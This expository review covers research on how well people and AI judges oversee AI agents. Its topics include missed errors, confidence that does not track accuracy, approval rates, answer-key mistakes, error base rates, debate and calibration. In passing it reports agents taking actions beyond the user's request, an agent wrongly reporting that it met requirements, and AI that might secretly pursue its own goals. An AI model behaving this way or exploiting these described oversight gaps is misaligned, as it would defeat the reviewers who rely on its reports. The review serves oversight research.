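An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by browsing websites, editing files or running code. The person overseeing it gets the finished work and a long record of those steps, and has to decide whether to accept the work. Unlike a judge in a debate, who hears arguments about a single question, this reviewer hears nobody argue against the work. The error could be in any of the steps, or in a step the agent should have taken but didn't.

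Few people read the whole record, so the agent's own summary matters a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the summary could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Summaries are supposed to leave out routine steps, but these covered about the same share of the work whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent, so a reviewer can't use coverage to tell which sessions need a closer look.

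Reviewing finished work is only one part of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it as it ran. Reviewing finished work is easier to study than these other activities because an experimenter can show every reviewer the same work with the same error.

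### A clearer screen and more confident reviewers

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. They first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find. This happened six times, and only three of the users noticed.

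The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Reviewers caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They also liked the checklist most and the flowchart least. But each design was tested on a different set of questions, and some sets may have been easier. Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

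For the final experiment, the researchers built a new screen around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Another 12 employees used both this screen and the standard one, which showed the full list of steps. On each screen they reviewed four answers, two right and two wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They said whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence in that verdict from 1 to 7.

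| | Standard screen | New screen | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Seconds taken to catch an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |

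Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

The published averages are precise enough to work out the counts behind them. On both screens, reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and accepted the other 11, so over-reliance did not change. Accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48 only because reviewers rejected two correct answers on the standard screen and none on the new one.

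Confidence also became less useful for finding mistakes. On the standard screen, reviewers' confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a correct answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so a supervisor could have rechecked the less confident acceptances first. On the new screen, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, and this strategy would have been no better than picking acceptances at random.

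Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green ticks could have added to reviewers' confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met it.

Twelve people are too few to settle whether the new screen helps or harms. Reviewers caught the same number of errors on both screens, but with only 24 wrong answers per screen, the data are compatible with a true difference of more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The result for confidence in missed errors is only slightly firmer, because its interval barely excludes zero, it rests on 11 missed errors per screen, and it is one of several comparisons between subsets of the verdicts. The calculation also treats the two sets of missed errors as independent, although the same people reviewed answers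 on both screens. The interval for speed includes zero, so the paper's conclusion that reviewers found errors faster is uncertain too.

A sample this small can still reveal a large problem. People who knew about agents, had the full record and could search the web missed 22 of 48 errors. The experiment is also a good reason to test any similar screen on many more people before relying on it, particularly if reviewers say it makes them feel more confident.

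### Programmers and silent defects

In a larger experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it contained an error that made the automated checks fail. In the rest, it had a silent defect, an error that the researchers had planted and the automated checks did not detect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

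After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

They left 43 of the 71 silent defects unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence 4 or 5. Their confidence averaged about 4.25 when they had fixed the defect and 4.05 when they hadn't, a difference too small to be much use to a supervisor.

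One task was to add up what each gym member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers recorded from each programmer's messages and tests whether the programmer had tried anything that could expose the defect. The 43 failures break down as follows.

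| How far the programmer got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Programmers did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a study that recorded only whether they checked would have given a very reassuring result. Most of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. Some programmers asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, without working out for themselves what might be wrong.

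Halfway through, the programmers learned how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that it had become better calibrated. The programmers were probably less overconfident in the second round, but only because they fixed more defects. Since everyone got the feedback, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice.

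A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the evidence is weak. If the result holds up, an experiment that shows reviewers one error after another will overestimate how well they would do with an agent that rarely fails.

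### Feeling sure and having checked

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | What it means | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully reviewers think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural | What reviewers visibly did to check the work | Reading code, running examples, returning to the requirements, questioning the agent |
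| Effective | Whether reviewers found and fixed the defect | The final code |

Effective oversight in this sense is close to accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong. It does not count false alarms, such as when a programmer "corrects" code that was already right.

Of the two ratings of perceived oversight, confidence and thoroughness, only thoroughness was clearly higher when programmers fixed the defect (4.14) than when they did not (3.49). Sixteen programmers fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded, and only one rated themselves less thorough on that task.

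A programmer's thoroughness rating was informative mainly relative to that programmer's other ratings. Programmers rated themselves as more thorough than usual on tasks where they spent more time or ran more examples than usual. But those who generally gave high ratings did not check significantly more than those who generally gave low ones. A supervisor should therefore look for tasks that a reviewer rated below their own average, rather than set one cut-off for everybody.

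Time spent showed a similar pattern. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but the 10.8 minutes include the time taken to fix it. The thoroughness ratings have a related weakness, because programmers gave them after the task. Someone who has just found a bug has good reason to feel thorough, so the rating may partly result from success.

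One experiment helps with the first problem because its reviewers had nothing to fix. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions together with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's output breaks a stated rule. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct and rated how fully it described what the function does. They took 123 seconds on average when they recognised that an assertion was wrong and 97 seconds when they mistakenly accepted it. For correct assertions, right and wrong verdicts took almost the same time.

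Even this doesn't prove that people catch more errors because they take longer. In a follow-up, ten programmers who thought aloud mostly used counterexamples to confirm that an assertion was wrong when they already suspected it. People therefore probably spent some of the extra 26 seconds after they had found the error.

Time is also a poor way to compare different tasks. In the experiment with silent defects, programmers averaged 8.7 minutes on a scheduling task, and only one of 12 fixed its defect. They averaged 6.1 minutes on the refund task, and nine of 12 fixed that defect.

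The assertion experiment confirms that confidence is a poor guide to errors. Programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or wrong and whether they judged it rightly or wrongly.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment describing what they checked. Comments that left out part of the check raised reviewers' confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, but Kaufman and colleagues found a statistically significant drop only when comparing incomplete comments with exact ones. As with the new Magentic-UI screen, an explanation that looked helpful made reviewers more confident without making them better at finding errors.

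These results suggest that experimenters should ask reviewers what they did, as well as how sure they are. Reviewers can report what they checked from memory, but to know how sure to be, they would need some idea of the errors they overlooked. A specific question, such as which requirements they tested and with what input, should work better than a general rating of thoroughness. The experimenter could compare the answers with the log, even when nobody knows whether the work is correct. Nobody has yet tested whether such answers predict caught errors better than ratings do. They would still not reveal every failure, since in five of the programmers' tasks, evidence of the defect appeared on the screen and nobody acted on it.

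### Approval rates

Some agents ask for permission before actions such as sending a message or buying something. The approval rate is the share of these requests that the user allows. It is an agreement rate for actions and has the same weakness.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that could measure more than this. Each participant's assistant attempts 18 actions, 11 necessary for the task and seven beyond what the user asked for. A perfect overseer would allow exactly the 11 necessary actions, an approval rate of 61%. Someone who allowed all seven excessive actions and only four necessary ones would have the same approval rate but make the right decision 22% of the time.

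Participants also rate whether they felt in control and whether they were often unsure they had made the right choice. At the end, they review the actions the assistant carried out and mark each one as fine, unwanted or uncertain. These marks are useful because users and experimenters may disagree about which actions are excessive. They can't replace the experimenter's labels, though, because a user who never understood an action may mark it as fine.

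Studies also define approval differently. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors. The researchers recorded approval if participants let the playback continue and disagreement if they skipped ahead. Under this rule, a participant who stopped paying attention would be recorded as approving everything. Requiring a click to approve would at least show that the participant did something, though clicking "allow" can also become a habit.

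An oversight strategy can also reduce harmful actions without making people better at spotting them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four different strategies. With plan-based strategies, the agents took problematic actions less often, but people did not improve as much at correcting those actions once they were visible. No strategy was best on every self-report measure, and trust ratings showed the clearest differences between situations.

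Suppose an agent attempts 40 harmful actions in 100 tasks under one strategy and 20 under another, and users stop half of them in both cases. Under the second strategy, 10 harmful actions go through instead of 20, which is a benefit. But the users are no more vigilant, and if the agent later became more error-prone, they would still let through the same share. Experimenters should therefore report how often problems arose separately from how often people stopped them.

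### Feeling faster and being faster

The best-known comparison of perceived and measured performance with AI tools is about speed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with experienced software developers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers expected AI to cut the time they needed for tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so the developers' estimate afterwards was off by almost 40 percentage points.

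The slowdown itself is out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

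Self-reports have meanwhile become much more favourable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. A developer who uses AI to finish an elaborate chart in an hour rather than a day can report a large gain in speed even if the chart was hardly worth making.

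Some evidence suggests that people exaggerate. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may be better calibrated, or they may have become too sceptical.

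The survey can't show how large the exaggeration is. A threefold speed-up means 67% less time, far more than the 18% or 4% reductions in the second trial. But that trial was missing many of the tasks and people that benefit most from AI, and it covered different people and earlier tools than the survey. According to METR, the first trial is still the only study to compare a survey with a field experiment for the same people and measure.

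The developers in that trial misjudged the effect even though they had recorded their own working times, probably because they had to guess how long each task would have taken without AI. Reviewers who say a new screen helps them find errors must also guess how they would have done without it. They know less than the developers did, since nobody has told them which errors they missed.

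## Getting a ground truth, and what to do without one

Experimenters can count the errors a judge missed only if they know where the errors are. They can use answers a machine can check, errors they planted, questions experts have verified, texts the judge can't see, or outcomes that arrive later. These sources are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, but any of them can make a good judge look bad.

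### Answers a machine can check

A program that runs code or compares numbers doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, but it may check something slightly different from correctness. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 language models review hardware designs and took the ground truth from simulating each design. Of the first 120 designs that failed in simulation, six worked properly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the reviewers' apparent misses. The other 114 produced 59 misses in 1,368 verdicts, so the six must have produced about as many in 72, which means the models had correctly approved them about four times out of five.

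Graders can also reject a right answer because of its form. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a grader that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe a database benchmark that rejected 0.83 where the reference answer was 83%.

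The usual sign of such a fault is that good judges all fail on the same few cases. Before Mahmud removed the six designs, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the errors made by one code generator. Afterwards, nine of the twelve models missed none of them. Experimenters should check such cases by hand before concluding that judges have a blind spot.

### Planted errors

An experimenter who inserts an error into correct work knows where the error is, as in the experiment with silent defects. Planting errors also works for long reports and other work with no single right answer. The main risk is that planted errors are easier or harder to find than the ones AIs make.

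Mahmud compared real and planted errors directly on 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 errors made by AI code generators, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Each planted error changed a single operator, while the real errors were part of code written to look right.

Planted errors can also be too hard to spot. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries. People found these bugs harder to spot than a set of bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, but that set contained only bugs a person had already caught. Any collection of errors found by reviewers leaves out the ones reviewers can't find, which matter most for oversight. Mahmud's real errors avoid this problem because a simulator found them.

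Some researchers test whether planted errors are realistic by asking people to tell them from real ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers were right 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. But they knew that every example contained a bug, so the test doesn't show whether planted bugs are as easy to overlook as real ones. Comparing miss rates on the same tasks, as Mahmud did, is a better check.

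Judges should also have to point out the error. One of Mahmud's reviewers, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual fault in only 41%. An overall mark is even less informative. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes seven errors planted one at a time in a project that AI graders had given 95%. Only invented data lowered the mark substantially. A version that left out an adjustment still described in the write-up got 90%, and it's impossible to tell from the mark alone whether the graders missed the change or thought it unimportant.

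The supposedly correct cases need checking too, because a judge who rejects a "flawless" answer may well be right. McAleese and colleagues took answers that one contractor had rated flawless and showed them to a second, who gave a much lower rating 6% of the time. The figure was 24% when an AI critic had reported a problem and the second contractor could read its criticism. The difference doesn't measure how many faults people overlook, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had questioned, and the criticism may have persuaded some contractors to give a lower rating.

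### Questions that experts have verified

Expert-written questions cover subjects that no program can check, but their answer keys contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Ansari and colleagues' experts examined 152 AI answers that had been marked wrong on three sets of physics problems from public sources. They attributed 148 of these cases to the question, the key or the grader, and four to the AI.

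After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. The model averaged about 96 right answers before and 91 after, so the score rose mainly because the new total leaves out questions it had been failing. The experts also reviewed only questions on which the model had failed every time, so a question with a wrong key stayed in if the model's wrong answer matched that key.

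A fairer audit includes questions the AI seemed to get right. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this for medical questions, using an AI auditor that wasn't shown any model's answers. The auditor upheld complaints against 125 of 612 questions. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points and barely changed the ranking.

Errors in the answer key can distort results far more in an oversight experiment, because they are concentrated among the cases marked as AI errors. Suppose an AI answers 360 of 400 yes/no questions correctly, and the key is wrong on 20 questions picked at random. On average, the AI will be right on 18 of those 20, and all 18 will be marked as AI errors. The other two are real errors that will be marked correct. That leaves 56 cases marked as AI errors, of which 18 aren't errors at all, so a perfect judge appears to accept 32% of the AI's wrong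 answers. The problem gets worse as the AI improves, because false errors make up a larger share of the cases marked wrong.

One round of checking may not be enough. An expert working on *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. Mistakes also spread when people reuse questions. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), most of the wrong keys in JudgeBench, a test set for AI judges, come from an older benchmark to which a language model had added answer options, some of them defensible. The safest course is to have experts re-answer every AI-wrong case and a random sample of the others without having seen the key.

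Even a correct answer key is of little use if judges already know the answers or can look them up. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone checking the AI's work, and it stops helping once the AI knows everything the judge does.

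Rahman and colleagues screened their COVID-19 claims for several features, including plausible wrong versions and wording that didn't give away the answer, and kept 121. They also required that reliable sources could settle each claim, which makes the ground truth firmer but the answer easier to search for. Experimenters can limit this problem by recording judges' searches and dropping questions that judges can answer without the AI.

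### Hidden texts and later outcomes

Hiding a text from the judge keeps the judge from looking up answers, provided the text isn't online. But Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this replaces a gap in ability with a gap in information. They tried a different kind of gap by giving a calculator to the AI but not to the judge. To see which gap an experiment has, researchers could show the full text to a few judges. If those judges answer almost everything correctly, the experiment mainly tests whether a protocol gets the right quotations to the judge.

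Later outcomes can settle questions that nobody could answer at the time. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) used breast scans from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterward.

Such outcomes take time to collect and are often incomplete. A developer who rejects an AI's plan never learns whether it would have worked, so the cases with known outcomes are mostly ones that judges accepted. A sound decision can also turn out badly by chance. Experimenters should at least report how many accepted and rejected cases have no known outcome.

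### How many of the AI's answers should be wrong

With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, an experimenter needs about 5,000 reviews to observe 50 errors. If it's wrong half the time, 100 reviews are enough. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers therefore takes far fewer reviews to test whether a protocol helps judges tell them apart. But people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so this balanced test doesn't reliably predict how many judges would miss in practice.

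Evans and colleagues slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Using the single-session result to predict the miss rate in normal work would have underestimated it by a factor of 2.5.

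False alarms were slightly less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), although the difference could be due to chance. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test session, so a stricter cut-off for reporting cancer probably explains only part of the higher miss rate in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the test session was an experiment, which may have affected their performance.

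Laboratory experiments can change only the share of images that contain a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites one in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images had one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses on what seems to have been an easier task. All of these experiments had people look for something in a picture, and reviewers of AI work may behave differently.

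People still miss many rare cases when they are told how rare those cases are. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students classified blood cells as cancerous or not and knew in advance what share were cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. This is partly sensible, because someone who is unsure will make fewer mistakes by choosing the more common answer.

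People also learn the share from feedback. In a second experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the cells people had to classify were cancerous. People got feedback on a separate set of cells, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. When it was 50%, they missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Practice questions in an oversight experiment could have the same effect, so they should contain about the same share of errors as the real ones.

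Experimenters can tell judges that the AI is usually but not always right, as Recchia and colleagues did. A real overseer would know about as much. Every group should get the same wording. Judges may not believe it, so experimenters can ask them at the end what share of the answers they thought were wrong. The number of wrong answers should also vary from judge to judge, so that nobody can use elimination to work out whether the last answers are wrong. An AI judge that sees each case in a new conversation can't learn the share of wrong answers from experience, so its error rates should depend less on that share, unless the prompt states it.

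A researcher who can afford two experiments could first compare protocols on a balanced set, then test the best one by slowly planting errors in ordinary work, keeping their share realistic. The second experiment shows whether reviewers stay alert when they rarely find errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping reviewers alert costs more as the AI improves.

### Questions on which experts disagree

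All of these methods assume that somebody can eventually establish the right answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption fails for some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research needed to show that the next, more capable AI is safe. The research would produce an estimate of how likely it is that the new AI isn't secretly pursuing its own goals.

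Nobody can safely measure this by releasing the AI and waiting to see what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the new AI. Bowkis and colleagues call such questions fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criteria for a good answer and that reasonable experts may disagree. Researchers also have to combine the results. Ten reassuring papers that depend on the same mistaken theory may provide little more evidence than one, and it can be hard to tell that they share it.

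Debate and similar protocols split a hard question into smaller ones that a person can judge. Some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next AI. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols assume that a single person can answer each small question correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument also needs a stronger claim, that people's judgement on some of these questions is wrong in a consistent direction. Their main example is the wide belief among 19th-century physicists that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. This shows that a whole field can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers are wrong. They also accept that splitting a question helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and leave open how often that is true in alignment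 research.

For experiments, they suggest two kinds of stand-in with known answers. One is tasks that experts find easy to check and non-experts find hard, as in sandwiching. By definition, these exclude questions on which experts disagree. The other is research finished after the AI's training data ends. This can include questions that divided experts at the time, but only if somebody has since settled them.

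### Substitutes for a ground truth

When researchers have no right answer to compare with, they usually measure some kind of agreement. Suppose experts, judges and an AI all give the same wrong answers to 20 of 100 questions and are right on the rest. Judges using a protocol that always leads them to the truth will agree with the experts on 80 questions. Judges using a protocol that leaves the shared mistakes in place will agree with the experts on all 100, so the less accurate protocol will get a higher agreement score.

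| Substitute | What it can show | What it shows if everyone shares an error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Whether non-experts reach the experts' view | A judge who avoids the error scores worse |
| Agreement among judges | Whether the verdict depends on who gives it | Full agreement on the wrong answer |
| Agreement between AI and human judges | Whether the AI could replace the human judges | The AI looks reliable because it repeats the error |
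| Judgements revisited with hindsight | Whether later facts overturn the verdict | The error, but only if later facts expose it |

Adding judges doesn't help when most of them miss the same error. If each judge misses a certain kind of error 70% of the time, a majority of three independent judges misses it 78% of the time and a majority of seven misses it 87%. Epping and colleagues found that when cancerous cells were rare, majorities of seven students missed more of them than single students did. Asking the same AI repeatedly doesn't help either. Mahmud had three models judge each design five times, and 93% to 94% of the designs got five identical votes.

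Venkat and Anjali give an example of how such an error arises. Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical, and a reasonable database query returns 2. The true answer is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago. Any number of careful reviewers could approve the 2, since only the people who maintain the data know that the column is no longer filled in.

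Agreement is more useful when errors are at least partly independent. Venkat and Anjali had an AI answer each database question five times. Their system showed an answer without a warning only if at least four of the five agreed and some further checks found no problem. Those answers were right 95.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% of all answers. Agreement can also expose errors in an answer key. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models were marked wrong on 94 questions where at least eight of them gave the same answer. The audit upheld a complaint against 59 of those questions, though the auditor was also a language model and may have made the same mistakes.

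Researchers often justify using AI judges by comparing their judgments with people's. Venkat and Anjali used GPT-5.4 to label answers written by GPT-5.1, and two people who checked ten of the labels agreed with all ten. But if people would disagree with a quarter of all the labels, a check of ten would still show no disagreement about one time in eighteen.

They also asked an AI judge how likely each answer was to be right. The judge's stated confidence gave mixed results on its own. Averaging it with the agreement among the five answers raised the area under the curve on one benchmark from 0.749 to 0.837. But the judge was the same model that had written the answers, and a related model had produced the labels. The gain was smaller when they scored answers by matching query results instead, so part of it may come from related models making similar judgments.

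Hindsight is the only one of these substitutes that can bring in new facts, and without new facts a second look only provides a second opinion. But hindsight also biases the reviewer. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers doctors missed on earlier scans range from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the reviewer knows that cancer appeared later. Researchers who revisit old verdicts should therefore mix in cases that turned out well and hide the outcomes from the reviewer.

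### Carrying calibration over from known answers

A tempting remedy is to measure how overconfident judges are on questions with known answers and apply the same correction where there are none.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 AI judges on eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, coding and summarising. Small language models wrote 40 answers for each task, and the judges stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, for every pair of tasks, making 1,176 transfers. They also fitted the correction on just 16 labelled answers from the new task.

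The table gives results for the 448 transfers in the main part of the study. Temperature scaling moves all confidence ratings towards or away from 50% by a common factor. Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down.

| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling from another task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling from 16 answers on the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
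| Temperature scaling from another task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 answers on the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% and 9%, but the two results differ in both the method and the source of the labels. With temperature scaling alone, the gap narrows to 13% against 9%. Platt scaling probably transfers worse because its shift term reflects how often answers were right on the old task.

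Even the improvements are modest. Only one of the four corrections beat the score of 0.25 that a judge would get by always saying 50%. Most of these judges were so overconfident that almost any correction that pulled their ratings towards 50% would have helped.

Platt scaling fitted on another task seems to get riskier as judges improve, but a single strong judge is too few to establish this. Four somewhat larger models started with a Brier score of 0.299, and the carried-over correction made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge, started at 0.232. The carried-over correction worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while one fitted on 16 answers from the new task improved it by the same amount.

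Afrin and Shihab checked whether a large difference in accuracy between the two tasks predicts which transfers will fail, but its correlation with harm was only 0.25, and the true value could be zero. With answers from a second model, the correlation was 0.09.

They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task without labels or further assumptions. A judge could report exactly the same confidence on every new case in two possible worlds, but be right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The researcher sees the same data in both, so has to choose the same corrected figure. The best choice is 50%, which is wrong by 25 points either way.

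The proof applies equally to human judges, because it depends only on what the researcher can observe. The percentages in the table don't carry over to people, since the study had no human judges and most of the AI judges were small and poorly calibrated. People's overconfidence may be more consistent, but the study can't show whether it is.

Epping and colleagues did correct human ratings, using cells with known labels from the same task. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, correcting each person's ratings separately raised individual misses from 35–40% to about 60%. Also correcting the averages of nine people reduced misses to about 9%, with 3% false alarms. So correcting human ratings can work very well when the known and unknown cases are of the same kind, but the result depends heavily on the details of the correction.

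A researcher who wants to use the correction across tasks could first fit it on one task with known answers and check it on another, using the same human judges. If it worked, it would be more plausible that the correction also works on questions nobody can answer, but the researcher would still be assuming that judges are overconfident in the same way on those questions as on the test tasks.

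## Choosing what to compare the protocol with

An accuracy figure means little without a comparison, and different comparisons support different claims. Suppose judges using a protocol are right on 76% of the questions. That is a large improvement if they would have been right on 50% without help, but if the AI was right on 90%, they would have done better by copying its answers.

| Comparison | What it shows if the protocol does better | What it leaves open |
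|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | Judges do better with the protocol than with no help | Whether they only copied a knowledgeable AI |
| The judge's own answer before help | The same judges improved | Whether a second guess would have helped as much |
| The AI alone | The judge added something to the AI's answers | Whether the judge checked the AI's work or already knew some answers |
| Simple deference | Judges do better than by accepting everything the AI tells them | The same |
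| Assigned consultancy | Judges do better than when they hear one side, right half the time | Whether the protocol beats ordinary use of the AI |
| Open consultancy | Judges do better than when the AI argues for its own answer | Whether this would hold for an AI that tries to mislead |

Simple deference scores the same as the AI alone if the AI defends the answer it would give when asked directly. In assigned consultancy, where the AI often has to defend a different answer, simple deference scores only 50%.

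Simple deference never catches an error, so a protocol can score slightly below it and still be useful. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and judges using a protocol accept 95% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is about 93%, which is about 2 points worse than deference, but they catch 60% of the errors. Experimenters should therefore compare accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong as well as overall.

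### One protocol, several verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with several baselines, using AI judges and nine sets of questions. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. The results were much less consistent when they compared debate with the judge answering alone.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, three of the four judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. Giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions with no hidden article, only one of the four, GPT-3.5, did clearly better with debate. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments gave it little new information. If Kenton and colleagues had reported only the comparison with assigned consultancy, debate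 would have looked successful in every case.

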